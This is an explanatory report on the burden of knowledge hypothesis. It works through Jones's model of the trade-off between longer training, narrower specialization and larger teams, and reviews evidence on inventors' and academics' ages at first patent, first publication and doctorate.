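# The burden of knowledge: does accumulated science make new discoveries harder for humans?

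## What the burden of knowledge is

The burden of knowledge is a hypothesis in the economics of innovation that as a field accumulates results, each new generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, which changes how people do research and may slow it down. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, developed the idea. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that innovators can cope by studying for longer and by mastering a narrower field, but that both responses leave each of them less able to innovate alone, so they depend more on teams and economic growth suffers. The "Renaissance man" of the title is the scholar who could do original work in many subjects.

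Powered flight illustrates the change. On May 30, 1899, Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, with his brother Orville, wrote to the Smithsonian Institution asking what to read about human flight. He assured the institution that he was "not a crank" (The Henry Ford museum, *Second Page of a Letter From Wilbur Wright to the Smithsonian Institution*). The Smithsonian sent back four pamphlets and a short list of books and journals, and the shop's ledger for that June shows $5.50 spent on books about flying. Neither brother had gone to college or had any formal technical training (Scientific American, *Why Did the Wright Brothers Succeed When Others Failed?*). They flew in December 1903, four and a half years after the letter.

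Someone who wants to improve an airliner today has much more to learn. Compressor aerodynamics, combustion, composite materials and flight-control software are separate specialties with their own courses and journals, and an engineer who has mastered one normally leaves the other three to colleagues.

The comparison somewhat overstates the case for the hypothesis. Aeronautics barely existed as a science in 1899, so the Wrights had little to read, while a student hoping to contribute to celestial mechanics that year had two centuries of mathematics to learn. The burden depends on how much knowledge a field has accumulated, which the date indicates only roughly. New fields still require little prior learning at first. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, gives the example of the dot-com boom, when businesses such as online bookselling and internet search initially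 required relatively little technical training.

### Help and hindrance from what is already known

Existing knowledge supplies the material for new ideas, but it takes time to absorb. Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants expresses the benefit. Calculus, the periodic table and the sequenced genome each let people ask questions they could not have asked before. Jones points out that anyone who wants to stand on the giants' shoulders must first climb their backs, and that the climb can get harder as knowledge accumulates. *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024), a study of biomedical doctoral theses, describes a similar split in earlier research. Some scholars stress the growing educational load, while others stress that accumulated knowledge and new techniques may make original work easier over time. Both effects can occur together,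 so a field might advance faster than ever even as each entrant has to learn more to join it.

Jones reasons that if the number of papers in the world grows at a given rate each year, and the number one person has time to learn stays fixed, then the share of existing knowledge that person knows shrinks at the same rate. Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and their yearly output had been growing by an average of 5.5 percent a year, which doubles it every 13 years. At that rate, after 39 years, or three doublings, a researcher who reads as much as her predecessor did knows about an eighth as large a share.

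That calculation is crude because nobody needs the whole literature to add to one part of it, and many papers repeat or correct others. A general theory or a better textbook can also replace older work with something shorter to learn, which this report calls compression. Jones notes that a scientific revolution may temporarily reduce the training a field requires. The burden therefore grows only where new material accumulates faster than compression can replace the old.

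Researchers must also keep learning after the doctorate. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model of N researchers who either advance the front of knowledge or assimilate what others have found. In what the paper calls the high-information case, the speed of advance grows only with the square root of N, because researchers must stop to assimilate more often when the front moves faster. Four times as many researchers therefore move the front twice as fast, and each contributes half as much. This need to catch up is at best related to Jones's burden, which comes from knowledge accumulated in the past rather than from the number of colleagues now at work. Still, the model shows how output per researcher can fall even if no single step forward has become harder.

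### Why the burden differs from running out of easy discoveries

That last point distinguishes the burden of knowledge from another explanation for slowing progress, that people made the easiest discoveries first. The blog Cold Takes calls this "innovation as mining". On this view, ideas naturally get harder to find, and we should expect art and science to keep slowing down by default.

The burden of knowledge is the time and effort needed to learn the existing knowledge in a field. It is distinct from the depletion of easy discoveries. If a pill could teach a student all of that knowledge overnight, the burden would vanish, but the remaining problems would be just as hard. Depletion would never set in if there were an endless supply of discoveries, all equally easy for someone who understood the earlier work, but the burden would still grow as that work accumulated.

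Depletion and the burden also have different effects. If the easy discoveries have gone, a fully trained researcher should find less in each year of work, but she has no reason to start her career later or to narrow her field. Those changes point to the burden. Falling output per researcher fits either explanation, and so do larger teams, since a hard problem may need more people and bigger instruments even when everyone on the team understands all of it. A decline in music would be difficult to blame on the burden, because a composer presumably does not have to master every earlier symphony to write a good one.

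Writers often run the two ideas together. Eric Gilliam, in the newsletter FreakTakes, calls the burden of knowledge hypothesis flimsy from a historical perspective, but the hypothesis under attack there is that scientific ideas get significantly harder to find as knowledge progresses. Jones's narrower claim could survive that attack. Evidence that good ideas remain plentiful would tell against depletion and would leave open whether people now need longer to get ready to have them. (Jones's 2009 subtitle, "Is Innovation Getting Harder?", did not help to keep the questions apart.)

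### Longer training, narrower fields, larger teams

The knowledge frontier is the most advanced knowledge in a field, from which new work starts. Depth is how much a person must learn to reach the frontier of a given topic. Breadth is the range of topics in which one person reaches the frontier. Training time is roughly depth multiplied by breadth.

Suppose that a certain kind of invention draws on two topics, and that each takes four years to learn. An inventor trains for eight years and works alone. Knowledge then accumulates until each topic takes six years. Her successor has several ways to respond:

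- She can train for twelve years, master both topics and still work alone.
- She can learn one topic in six years and team up with someone who knows the other.
- She can learn one topic in six years, stay on her own, and settle for smaller inventions that need only that topic.

The hypothesis predicts these responses, and they can substitute for one another. In two of the three cases, the successor trains for less time than the original inventor did, even though every topic is now 50% deeper. An economist who tracked only training time would conclude that the burden had eased in those two cases, and one who tracked only team size would miss it in the first and last cases. Jones built a formal model of how people choose among these options, but the toy version is enough to show why no single trend can settle whether the burden has grown.

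This flexibility makes the hypothesis harder, but not impossible, to refute. It would fail in a field where the amount to learn grew but researchers did not train longer, cover fewer topics or work in larger teams. The hypothesis also implies that, at any given time, researchers in fields with more to learn should specialize and collaborate more than those in neighboring fields with less to learn.

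Recent data show that teams can grow without individual researchers clearly narrowing their work. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled 47,959 articles in six fields from 2010 to 2025. Between 2010 and 2022, team size grew by an estimated 37.3 percent. The topics within a single paper moved slightly closer together, by 0.0144 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also reconstructed the earlier publications of established authors and found no clear narrowing. Breadth was 0.0190 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0078 to 0.0459, so the true change could be zero.

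The growth in team size alone would look like strong support for Jones's hypothesis. The full results fit it a little awkwardly, because individual authors did not measurably narrow their range of topics and papers covered slightly less ground. But twelve years is short for a process that should take generations, and a measure of distance between topics would not detect authors specializing within one topic.

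People can also build on knowledge without learning it, a response that the usual list leaves out. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, gives the example of a software entrepreneur in the 2020s. In some sense, this person must learn the whole history of theoretical computing, chip design and networking before making a new product. In practice, the entrepreneur buys a MacBook and leaves the burden of learning to the people who make it.

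This is a fair correction to any argument that infers years of study directly from the size of the literature. The relevant depth is how much a researcher has to understand, and good tools reduce it. But the essay's example is also a form of specialization, in which people trade finished products instead of joining one team, so counts of coauthors would miss it. Tools help most with knowledge that a researcher only uses, and someone who wants to make a better chip still has to learn how chips work.

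### The measures

Researchers cannot observe depth directly, so they infer it from public records. Patents are especially useful because each one names its inventors and carries a date and a technological class. An inventor's successive patents therefore show how many partners she had and how often she changed fields. A solo inventor who changes fields less often than her predecessors is probably more specialized. Journal articles provide similar information through their author lists, subjects and references.

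Age at first work, such as a first patent or first major paper, is a proxy for the length of training. Longer training would raise this age, but so could waiting for a job or for money. Age at the doctorate is a more direct measure of education, though Jones calls it a noisy marker of the point where training stops and active research begins. Postdoctoral posts and learning on the job can further delay the start of active research.

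Citations, the references that later works make to an earlier one, are the standard measure of influence. Although they are easy to count, interpreting them is difficult. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert complained in 1977 that the field had no accepted theory of why scientists cite particular papers. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue that the many studies since have not solved the problem.

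Their target is a more elaborate use of citations. The disruption index, which goes back to work by Funk and Owen-Smith in 2017, is meant to capture whether a paper or patent displaced the sources it built on. The idea is that if later authors cite the new work and ignore its references, the new work has taken their place. If they cite it together with its references, it has extended an existing line of research. The version that Wu and colleagues used in 2019 is

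D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

where Ni is the number of later papers that cite only the focal work, Nj the number that cite both the focal work and its references, and Nk the number that cite only its references. The value runs from −1, when every later paper cites the focal work alongside its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites the focal work alone.

If three later papers cite a paper, two without citing any of its references and one citing at least one of them, and no other paper cites those references, then D = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Larrègue and Gingras use these numbers to point out that a paper with only three citations can have a positive score, though no one would consider it a major breakthrough. Scholars dispute whether the index measures originality at all.

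The third group of papers, Nk, pulls D toward zero. If three more papers cite the old references but not the focal work, D drops to (2 − 1)/6, or about 0.17, even though the papers that cite the focal work haven't changed. A paper that builds on very famous sources will therefore tend to score close to zero, however later papers cite it.

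## How researchers choose between longer training, narrower fields and teams

Researchers can use patents and citations to test the burden of knowledge hypothesis only if it makes definite predictions. Jones's formal model of the choice between longer training, narrower fields and teams provides those predictions.

In Jones's patent records, inventors over time started later in life, changed fields less often and worked in larger teams, as an informal version of the hypothesis would predict. Inventors in fields with deeper knowledge also specialized more and worked in larger teams, but their average age at first invention was almost the same as in shallow fields. Jones had to explain why inventors in deep fields don't start later if deeper knowledge takes longer to learn.

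### Choosing a career and a specialty

In the model, each person first chooses to be a production worker or an innovator. Innovators then choose an area of application, such as airplanes or drugs, and a specialty within it.

The topics in an area lie around a circle. This is a convenient shape because a circle has no ends, so no specialty is more central than any other, and specialties differ only in how much of the circle they cover. That share is the innovator's breadth, *b*, which can be anything up to 1. Let the area's depth, *D*, be the number of years a person would need to learn the whole circle up to the frontier. In the simplest version, training time is then

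E = b × D

Depth can differ between areas and change over time, but a student cannot do anything about it. She can only choose *b*.

Once trained, an innovator has ideas, and some of them require knowledge from outside her part of the circle. Suppose that each idea joins a topic she knows to another topic that is equally likely to lie anywhere on the circle. The share of ideas she can carry out alone is then *b*, the share of the circle she covers. If each idea joins a topic she knows to two others, the share is *b*². An innovator who covers half the circle can therefore carry out half of her two-topic ideas alone, but only a quarter of her three-topic ideas. She needs partners for the rest.

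So breadth costs years of work at the start of a career, and narrowness costs independence for the rest of it.

In the MIT lecture *Modeling Creativity and Technological Leadership*, Acemoglu (2016) describes each product line as a ladder on which every past improvement is a rung. An innovation combines ideas from two or more ladders picked at random, and the innovator has to learn all the rungs on each. While the ladders are short, one person can master all of them and start innovating early. As the ladders get longer, people start later. Eventually nobody can learn everything, so people specialize and form bigger and bigger teams.

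In that sketch, researchers first train for longer, and specialize only once training can't get any longer. In Jones's model, innovators can choose between longer training and narrower fields from the start, so the depth of knowledge can double without anyone studying for longer.

### What happens when depth doubles

In an area with a depth of 10, a student who wants a breadth of 1 trains for 10 years and can then carry out any idea in the area by herself. If she has 50 years between the start of training and retirement, she has 40 left for work. The table compares her position with three choices open to her successor if depth doubles to 20.

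| Depth | Breadth | Years of training | Years of work | Two-topic ideas she can carry out alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 100% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 14 | 36 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 50% |

A successor who learns everything loses 10 of her 40 working years. If she learns half, she keeps all 40 years but needs a partner for half her ideas. If she learns 70 percent, she loses four years and needs partners for 30 percent of her ideas.

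Her best choice depends on how much value she loses by relying on other people. Suppose that each halving of breadth reduces the value of a year's work by 16 percent, because she has to share the credit, spend time coordinating and drop some ideas for lack of a partner. (The value of a year's work is then proportional to *b* to the power of ¼.) If a year of work at full breadth counts as one unit, the 20-year training leads to a career worth 30 units, the 14-year training to one worth 32.9, and the 10-year training to one worth 33.6. She therefore does better to narrow her field, though not by much. Narrowing further, to a breadth of 0.4, would save another two years of training but leave her slightly worse off, with 33.4.

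The best training time is 10 years at either depth, and this is not a coincidence. The value of a career is

V = (50 − E) × (E / D)^¼

Depth enters the calculation only as a divisor, so greater depth reduces the value of every possible career by the same percentage and doesn't change which one is best. Someone who has trained for 10 years and is considering an 11th would lose about 2.5 percent of her working life, or one year in 40. The extra breadth would raise the value of each remaining year by about the same percentage. This balance holds whether depth is 10, 20 or 200, so she responds to greater depth only by narrowing her field.

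This is one solution to Jones's puzzle, but it depends on the penalty for narrowing staying the same however narrow the innovator already is. The 16 percent figure is arbitrary and does not matter much. Suppose instead that the first halving of breadth reduces a year's value by 20 percent, the next by 29 percent and the one after that by 36 percent, as happens if the value is proportional to b / (b + ⅓). At a depth of 10, the best choice is still full breadth and 10 years of training. At a depth of 20, it is a breadth of about 0.64 and nearly 13 years of training.

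In both versions, greater depth of knowledge makes researchers specialize more and need partners more. It makes them train longer only when each further narrowing of their field does more harm than the last.

### Why anyone enters a deep field

With the constant penalty, the best career is worth 40 units in the field of depth 10 and 33.6 units in the field of depth 20. If ideas were worth the same in both fields, all students would choose the shallower one.

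But their choices change how much ideas pay. As students move into the shallow field, more of them pursue the same opportunities and each can expect to earn less. Good ideas in the deep field go unclaimed, and the few people who can work on them earn more. Students stop shifting between fields when a given amount of innovation pays about 19 percent more in the deep field than in the shallow one, because they can then expect the same lifetime income from either (33.6 × 1.19 ≈ 40).

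The same reasoning applies to the choice between innovation and production work. If a production worker earns for all 50 years and an innovator for only 40, the innovator has to expect to earn 25 percent more per year, or too few people will train as innovators.

The higher pay in the deep field does not encourage people there to train for longer, because each extra year in a classroom means giving up a year of that higher pay. The careers rank in the same order with the 19 percent premium as without it. With the premium, a career that starts after 10 years of training is worth 40 units, compared with 39.2 for one that starts after 14 years and 35.7 for one that starts after 20.

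People in the two fields therefore earn the same over a lifetime and train for the same length of time, but those in the deeper field are more specialized and depend more on partners. Jones found the same pattern when he compared inventors across fields. Those in deeper fields started at similar ages to the others, but were more specialized and worked more in teams.

The equality of incomes is only an expectation, and it applies to people who would be willing to enter either field. A student who loves number theory may choose it despite lower pay. Universities often pay by rank, which keeps salaries from rising much where innovators are scarce, and few 18-year-olds know what inventors in different industries earn over a lifetime. When pay cannot adjust, a deep field may stay short of people. Those who enter it still have to choose between narrowing their focus and training longer, so the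 prediction about training in this example does not require incomes to be exactly equal.

### Why training might lengthen in every field at once

With a constant penalty, people in the example respond to greater depth only by narrowing, so training should not lengthen over time, whereas Jones found that inventors' age at first invention rose. A penalty that grows as people narrow would lengthen training over time, but it would also make inventors in deep fields start later than those in shallow ones. To match both the rise over time and the similar starting ages across fields, something has to lengthen training in all fields at about the same time.

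Longer careers would lengthen training in all but the shallowest fields. If people had 60 years between the start of training and retirement instead of 50, the best training time in the example would rise from 10 years to 12 in every field with a depth of at least 12. In the field of depth 10, a student would still stop after 10 years, having learned the whole circle. Training would also lengthen if working with others became harder in every field, because breadth would be worth more to everyone.

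A third possibility is a common core that all innovators have to learn. Suppose everyone now needs five years of mathematics, statistics and computing that earlier generations did not need. Nobody can avoid the core by choosing a narrower specialty. In every field with a depth of at least 9, the best plan in the example is then five years on the core and nine on the specialty, or 14 years in total.

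Jones's full model is richer than this example and accounts for his findings over time and across fields together. The example still shows that later starting ages don't by themselves prove that the burden of knowledge has grown. A growing common core delays the start of research and is a burden of knowledge in the strict sense, but longer careers would also delay it, even if there were no more to learn than before.

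Because of the common core, multiplying breadth by depth can also overstate training time. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* suggests that knowledge is shaped more like a tree, in which one finding opens the way to several others. It also considers a structure in which each new finding depends on a set of earlier ones, possibly from different domains. In either structure, two topics can share prerequisites. If they share four years of groundwork and each needs three more years of its own, a student masters one topic in seven years and both in ten, whereas multiplication would give 14 years for both. When the groundwork makes up most of the training, narrowing to one topic saves little time.

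### What would count against the model

No single trend can refute the model, because the responses can replace one another. Several other observations would be awkward for it:

- People in deep fields specialize less and work in smaller teams than people in comparable shallow ones.
- A large body of knowledge suddenly reaches a field, and its researchers carry on as before. The end of the Soviet Union, which released previously hidden mathematics, was close to an experiment of this kind. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* reports that teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematics had been strong, as the model predicts.
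- A new theory makes much of a field's old knowledge unnecessary, but the next generation of researchers is no broader, starts no earlier and works in teams just as large.
- Teams grow although all their members have the same training. The extra people would then be supplying labor or money rather than missing knowledge.
- Researchers become narrower, yet they carry out broad projects alone as often as their predecessors did.

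The model is consistent with equal training times in deep and shallow fields, and also with somewhat longer training in deep fields if the drawbacks of narrowing grow as researchers specialize further. Comparing the ages at which researchers start work in different fields therefore gives the model little support. Specialization and teamwork provide stronger tests.

Those tests need a measure of depth, and Jones had to construct one because no public record contains it. His results held when he controlled for other differences between fields. But any such measure could mislead if it also reflected something else that makes teams larger. For example, if the measure rated fields with more researchers as deeper, "deep" fields might have larger teams simply because partners were easier to find.

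### Whether depth only grows

The model allows depth to fall. If depth in the example dropped from 20 back to 10, a student could again learn the whole circle in 10 years and work alone. But the burden gets worse over the long run only if depth grows on average, and *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that depth has to grow.

The essay's main example is astronomy. Ptolemy's model placed the Earth at the center of the heavens and needed epicycles, small circles that moved along larger ones, to match the paths of the planets. According to the essay, Copernicus's Sun-centered model removed this burden "in an instant", and nobody needed the Ptolemaic apparatus to make the next improvement, which replaced circular orbits with ellipses. The essay's other examples of this pattern are the changes from alchemy to chemistry and from Newtonian mechanics to relativity.

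A chemist today can ignore almost all of alchemy, but physics students still learn Newtonian mechanics before relativity, because it remains accurate at everyday speeds and makes relativity easier to understand. The astronomical case is weaker than it looks, because Copernicus's own model still had epicycles, and Johannes Kepler, who introduced elliptical orbits, knew Ptolemaic astronomy well and tried some of its methods on the orbit of Mars before giving them up.

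Kepler's experience suggests that compression mostly helps later generations. A field may be hardest to learn for the researchers who simplify it, because they usually have to understand the old theory well enough to see what is wrong with it. Students can skip the old theory once its replacement has reached the textbooks.

Whether the compression of knowledge keeps up with its accumulation is an empirical question. A few famous revolutions are not enough to answer it, because fields also add a great deal of material between them.

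### Whether people can learn faster

Depth in the example is measured in years, so it depends on how fast people learn as well as how much there is to know. If the necessary material grows by 2 percent a year and students learn at a constant speed, depth doubles in 35 years. If students learn 1 percent faster each year, depth doubles in about 70 years. If they learn 2 percent faster each year, depth doesn't rise.

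Albert Einstein wrote in 1932 that the capacity of the human intellect to assimilate knowledge "is and remains strictly limited", and that individual investigators would inevitably confine themselves to smaller and smaller parts of science. Brains have presumably not changed much since then, but better teaching and notation increase how much a student can learn in a year. A search engine can find in seconds an article that once took an afternoon in the library, but it saves much less time for a student who then has to work through a difficult proof in the article. The assumption that people learn at a fixed speed is therefore too strict for finding information, but more plausible for understanding it.

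A related simplification is that innovators finish learning before they start work. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, researchers alternate between learning and discovery. If the burden of knowledge consists mostly of catching up during a career, age at first invention will understate it. For example, someone who trains for 10 years and then spends a fifth of a 40-year career catching up has spent 18 years learning, but her age at first invention reflects only the first 10.

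Knowledge can also go out of date. In a separate model by Acemoglu, managers acquire the average technology of the period in which they are born. Their knowledge loses value as technology advances, which gives younger managers an advantage in the radical innovations that start new clusters of technology. If innovators' knowledge ages in the same way, a very long initial education becomes less worthwhile, since some of what a student learns in her first year will be obsolete by her 20th. She would do better to start work sooner and learn more on the job. This would again keep starting ages down without reducing the burden of knowledge.

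### How cheaply partners can pool what they know

People in the model face a trade-off only because partners are useful but imperfect substitutes for one's own knowledge. If two people who each knew half the circle could always work as well as one person who knew all of it, students could specialize as much as they liked and make up for it by forming teams, so the burden would do little harm. If partners were useless, anyone with a broad project would have to train for the full 20 years.

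The work of coordinating with partners may also grow faster than the team. Suppose that students keep training for 10 years while depth rises from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80. Covering the whole circle takes one person at first, then two, four and eight. Two people form one pair, but eight form 28, and the members of any pair may need to explain something to each other. Teams can limit this work by dividing into groups or relying on a leader, though a leader then needs enough breadth to understand what everyone is doing.

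Some projects are easier to divide than others. Two engineers who agree on a plug and a voltage can design a lamp and a power supply without learning much about each other's work. A chemist and a cell biologist trying to find out why a drug fails may have to learn much of each other's subject before they can agree on what went wrong. A field can also make collaboration easier by writing manuals and setting common standards.

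A partner can help carry out an idea, but someone has to think of it first. A chemist who knows no cell biology may never notice that a chemical method would solve a biological problem, and so may never look for a partner. Studying failed collaborations would not reveal this drawback of narrower fields, because no collaboration would have started.

Research on scientific teams suggests that specialists working together canneasily replace individuals with broad knowledge. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) used 49 million publications from 1900 to 2020 to classify 3 million scientists as generalists or specialists, according to how they moved between disciplines. Teams with a larger share of generalists produced more innovative research, even after the researchers controlled for the diversity of the knowledge involved. If specialists could pool their knowledge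 perfectly, it should not have mattered whether a team's knowledge was spread across several specialists or held by a few generalists.

Generalists may also differ from specialists in other ways, such as being more curious or having jobs that let them take more risks, and either difference might explain part of the result. Generalists publish fewer papers on average and have become less common over time. Both facts fit the idea that breadth helps a team but puts the person who acquires it at a disadvantage.

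Nee and colleagues report more mixed evidence. They estimated that combining breadth with depth brought an extra return of only 0.7 percent, with an interval from −4.9 to 6.6 percent. This is no evidence that people with both have a special advantage, though the interval is consistent with a modest one. Between 2010 and 2022, the range of knowledge that papers cited widened by 0.0273, while the papers' own topics moved slightly closer together on the same scale. Larger teams were thus drawing on slightly more varied sources for slightly narrower papers, as one would expect if their members were pooling different expertise. However, the widening was barely distinguishable from zero, with a lower bound of 0.0002.

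Employment also limits how researchers can pool their knowledge. An engineer cannot easily recruit the person who best complements her if that person works for a competitor. The economists Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang point out that existing models of inventor teams leave out the boundaries between firms, and they make these central to their own account of who works with whom. If they are right, an inventor who expects to join a small firm has more reason to train broadly than one who expects to join a large laboratory, even in the same field.

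## Whether scientists and inventors start later

Jones's model predicts that each generation of innovators will seek more education than the last, so people should be older when they produce their first original work. In the model, larger markets or more valuable ideas make the extra education worthwhile, and people also narrow their fields if the burden of knowledge grows fast enough. Testing for a later start takes more than birth dates, because a research career has no single starting point. It might begin with a doctorate, a first article, a first patent or a first grant, and the trends differ. Most of these measures show people starting later up to the 1990s or 2000s, after which some level off and others reverse.

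### First patents

US patents name their inventors but do not give their ages. For the 2005 working-paper version of his study, Jones looked inventors up on a public website that listed the birthdays of 135 million Americans. He had names and zip codes for 224,152 inventors and found a unique match for about a quarter of them.

Jones's patent records began in 1975, so an inventor who had patented only before then could look like a beginner when he or she patented again. To limit this error, Jones counted only people who first appeared in the records after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, or a little under a year in total by 1999, when the data ended. It rose in all six broad classes of technology and in 29 of 36 narrower ones. Adjusting for larger teams and a changing mix of technologies made no difference.

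The inventors whose birthdays Jones found were not a random sample, as he acknowledges. The age window may matter more. Suppose that inventors get their first patents at ages spread evenly from 25 to 45, and that this range then shifts to 27 to 47 because everyone starts two years later. In a window from 25 to 35, the average rises by only half the true delay, from 30 to 31. In a window from 35 to 45, the average stays at 40. Jones found no upward trend in windows that began at 35. A delay that affected everyone could leave much the same pattern as one that affected only people who start young.

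The average age at first patent hardly differed between fields. It was about 29 in 30 of the 36 categories, and nearly the same for furniture as for nuclear technology. Jones also estimated how much earlier knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. A large increase in this count (one standard deviation) went with a first patent at most a tenth of a year later. Whatever delayed inventors therefore affected nearly every technology.

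A much larger study suggests the opposite for later years. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, matched the ages of more than a million US inventors, taken from online directories, to patents granted from 1976 to 2018. Among inventors with more than one patent, those who started in the most recent decade got their first patent at a younger age than those who started in the decade before.

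Kaltenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The number of patents has risen rapidly, so the patent office may have lowered its standard, which would let people succeed sooner. Teams have also grown, which may make it easier for a young inventor to get her name on a patent.

Neither reason means there is less to learn. If patents have become easier to get, a first patent marks a smaller achievement than it used to. And a 27-year-old who joins a team of five may understand only her own part of the invention, in which case she started early by specializing instead of training for longer.

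The comparison also leaves out inventors with only one patent, who make up almost half of all inventors. Some of them started recently and have not had time for a second. Still, the study is the best evidence on age at first patent after Jones's data ended, and it shows no sign that the delay continued. Both findings could be right if the age at first patent rose until about 2000 and then fell.

A first patent may not mark the start of a career. Most of the repeat inventors got theirs in their late 20s or early 30s, but a significant number got theirs in their 40s or later. An engineer might work for 15 years in a job that gives her no reason to patent anything, then move to a company that routinely files for patents. Her late first patent would reflect the change of employer. This is a good reason for Jones to have excluded people whose first patent came after 35, though excluding them makes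 a general delay harder to see.

### The average age of all inventors

Ejermo and Jung (2012), in *Demographic patterns and trends in patenting*, matched about 79 percent of the Swedish inventors named on European patent applications to official records of age and education. The inventors' average age rose from 45.2 in 1985 to 46.3 in 1996, then fell to 43.4 in 2007. Over the same period, the share with at least two years of higher education rose from 44 to 76 percent, and the share with doctoral-level education rose from about 14 to 29 percent.

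Ejermo and Jung call their findings a "serious challenge" to Jones's claim that a growing body of knowledge delays important inventions. They stress that the youngest inventors worked in new and fast-growing technologies. In 2005–07, inventors' average age was 37.4 in microstructures and nanotechnology and 37.8 in computer technology, compared with 43.5 across all inventors.

The growth of fields with younger inventors explains part of the fall in average age. Electrical engineering, which had the youngest inventors of five broad fields, grew from 9 percent of the records in 1985–87 to 32 percent in 2005–07. But the average age also fell within all five fields between 1995–97 and 2005–07. The longer trend is more mixed, since inventors in chemistry and in instruments were about a year older in 2005–07 than in 1985–87.

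*Demographic patterns and trends in patenting* (Jung and Ejermo, 2014), the journal version of the study, offers three explanations: a need to keep renewing one's knowledge, new technological opportunities, and a greater general tendency to patent. The first would favor recent graduates over people who learned a technology that is now outdated. The UCLA Anderson Review reports a similar argument by Esposito, who argues in a 2024 paper on inventors' ages that ideas lose value over time. If so, economic models may overstate how much a new inventor has to learn.

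The Swedish figures are weaker evidence against a delay than they seem, because they cover all inventors, not just beginners, and count each inventor once per patent. Suppose a country has equal numbers of beginners, aged 32 on average, and veterans, aged 52. The average age is 42. If beginners come to outnumber veterans two to one, the average falls to 40, even if the average age of beginners has risen to 34. Something like this may have happened in Sweden, where the number of records doubled in the decade when the average age fell.

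The Swedish study shows that longer education does not necessarily raise the age of active inventors, so the spread of doctorates among inventors does not prove that they start later.

In the United States, by contrast, the average age of inventors rose by about three years between 2000 and 2016, and the share under 36 fell by almost four percentage points. These figures come from research that linked inventors to their employment records, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026).

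That may not support the hypothesis, because the whole US workforce aged over this period, and inventors who retire later raise the average age even if nobody starts later. This could also explain why US inventors as a group grew older while those getting their first patent grew younger in the data of Kaltenberg and colleagues.

### First articles in mathematics and economics

Mathematics is a cleaner test than invention because mathematicians need no laboratory and little money, and a graduate student can publish a theorem without waiting for an employer to take an interest.

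Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, compiled data on 48,851 researchers who published in ten top mathematics journals over 64 years, and added birth years from public sources. They found that the average age at which researchers first published in any of these journals rose significantly.

In his doctoral thesis, *Die Last des Wissens* ("The Burden of Knowledge"), Brendel (2018) found ages for 840 mathematicians who were between 25 and 45 when their first article appeared in the journals he covered. Their average age at that first article was 28.3 in 1950 and in the early thirties by the 1960s. It reached 35.4 in 2012 but dropped to 33.4 in 2013, so the annual figures are noisy. Brendel estimates a rise of about 0.9 to 1.1 years per decade over the whole period, with a flatter trend in the later years. Starting from 1960, the estimate is about 0.8.

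Economists started later too. Among 2,656 economists, the average age at first article was 32.5 in 1970, 30.8 in 1973 and 37.2 in 2014, so measuring from 1973 instead of 1970 adds 1.7 years to the rise. After allowing for differences between journals, subfields and authors, Brendel estimates the trend at about half a year per decade. Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, also report that economists' age at first publication rose over 45 years.

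A "first article" here means the first in a particular set of journals. In economics, the age at first article rose by around one year per decade in the top journals, about twice as fast as in economics journals generally. Brendel suspects that young economists now publish elsewhere first because the best journals have become harder to get into. Mathematicians may do the same, and a researcher who publishes in lesser journals first has not started late in any sense that matters to the hypothesis. Public sources may also be more likely to give birth years for people who became well known.

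One explanation for younger inventors is that joining a team lets people get their names on work sooner. If so, those who start out in larger teams should be younger. Among the mathematicians, first-time authors were about 1.2 years older for each additional author on the article. Among the economists, team size made no clear difference to age. Large teams may well help young inventors, but they do not seem to lead to earlier first articles in these two subjects.

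### Time to the doctorate

The length of doctoral study is closer to what the hypothesis is about. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives the median years from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate for US doctorates since 1974.

| Field | 1974 | 1994 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 7.3 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
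| Physical sciences | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7.0 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Engineering | 7.7 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 7.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Education | 12.5 | 19.7 | 15.6 |

Jones's paper relied on evidence from the period when these numbers were rising. He cited a National Research Council report, which found that from 1967 to 1986 the age at which people earned doctorates rose in all major fields, because they spent longer in their programs. In science and engineering overall, about two-thirds of the increase after 1974 has since disappeared. Mathematicians now take exactly as long as they did in 1974, and engineers take slightly less time.

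The accumulation of knowledge alone can hardly explain this rise and fall, unless knowledge was compressed faster than it accumulated in every one of these fields after the 1990s. It seems more likely that universities, students and funders changed how long a doctorate lasts. Thesis topics may also have become narrower, which would let students finish sooner even as each subject got deeper.

Years since the bachelor's degree include time spent outside universities, and education is the extreme case. In 2024, the median new doctor of education had earned a bachelor's degree 15.6 years earlier but had started the doctoral program only 5.5 years earlier. In science and engineering, the corresponding numbers were 8.0 and 5.6 years. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups therefore came before the doctoral program.

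Measuring from entry to graduate school excludes some of the time people spent outside education. Measured this way, the median time to a doctorate in science and engineering rose from 6.4 years in 1974 to 7.7 in 1994, then fell to 6.8 in 2024. Roughly two-thirds of the rise up to 1994 therefore came after entry to graduate school. This is consistent with some increase in the time spent learning, but the net increase over 50 years is less than five months.

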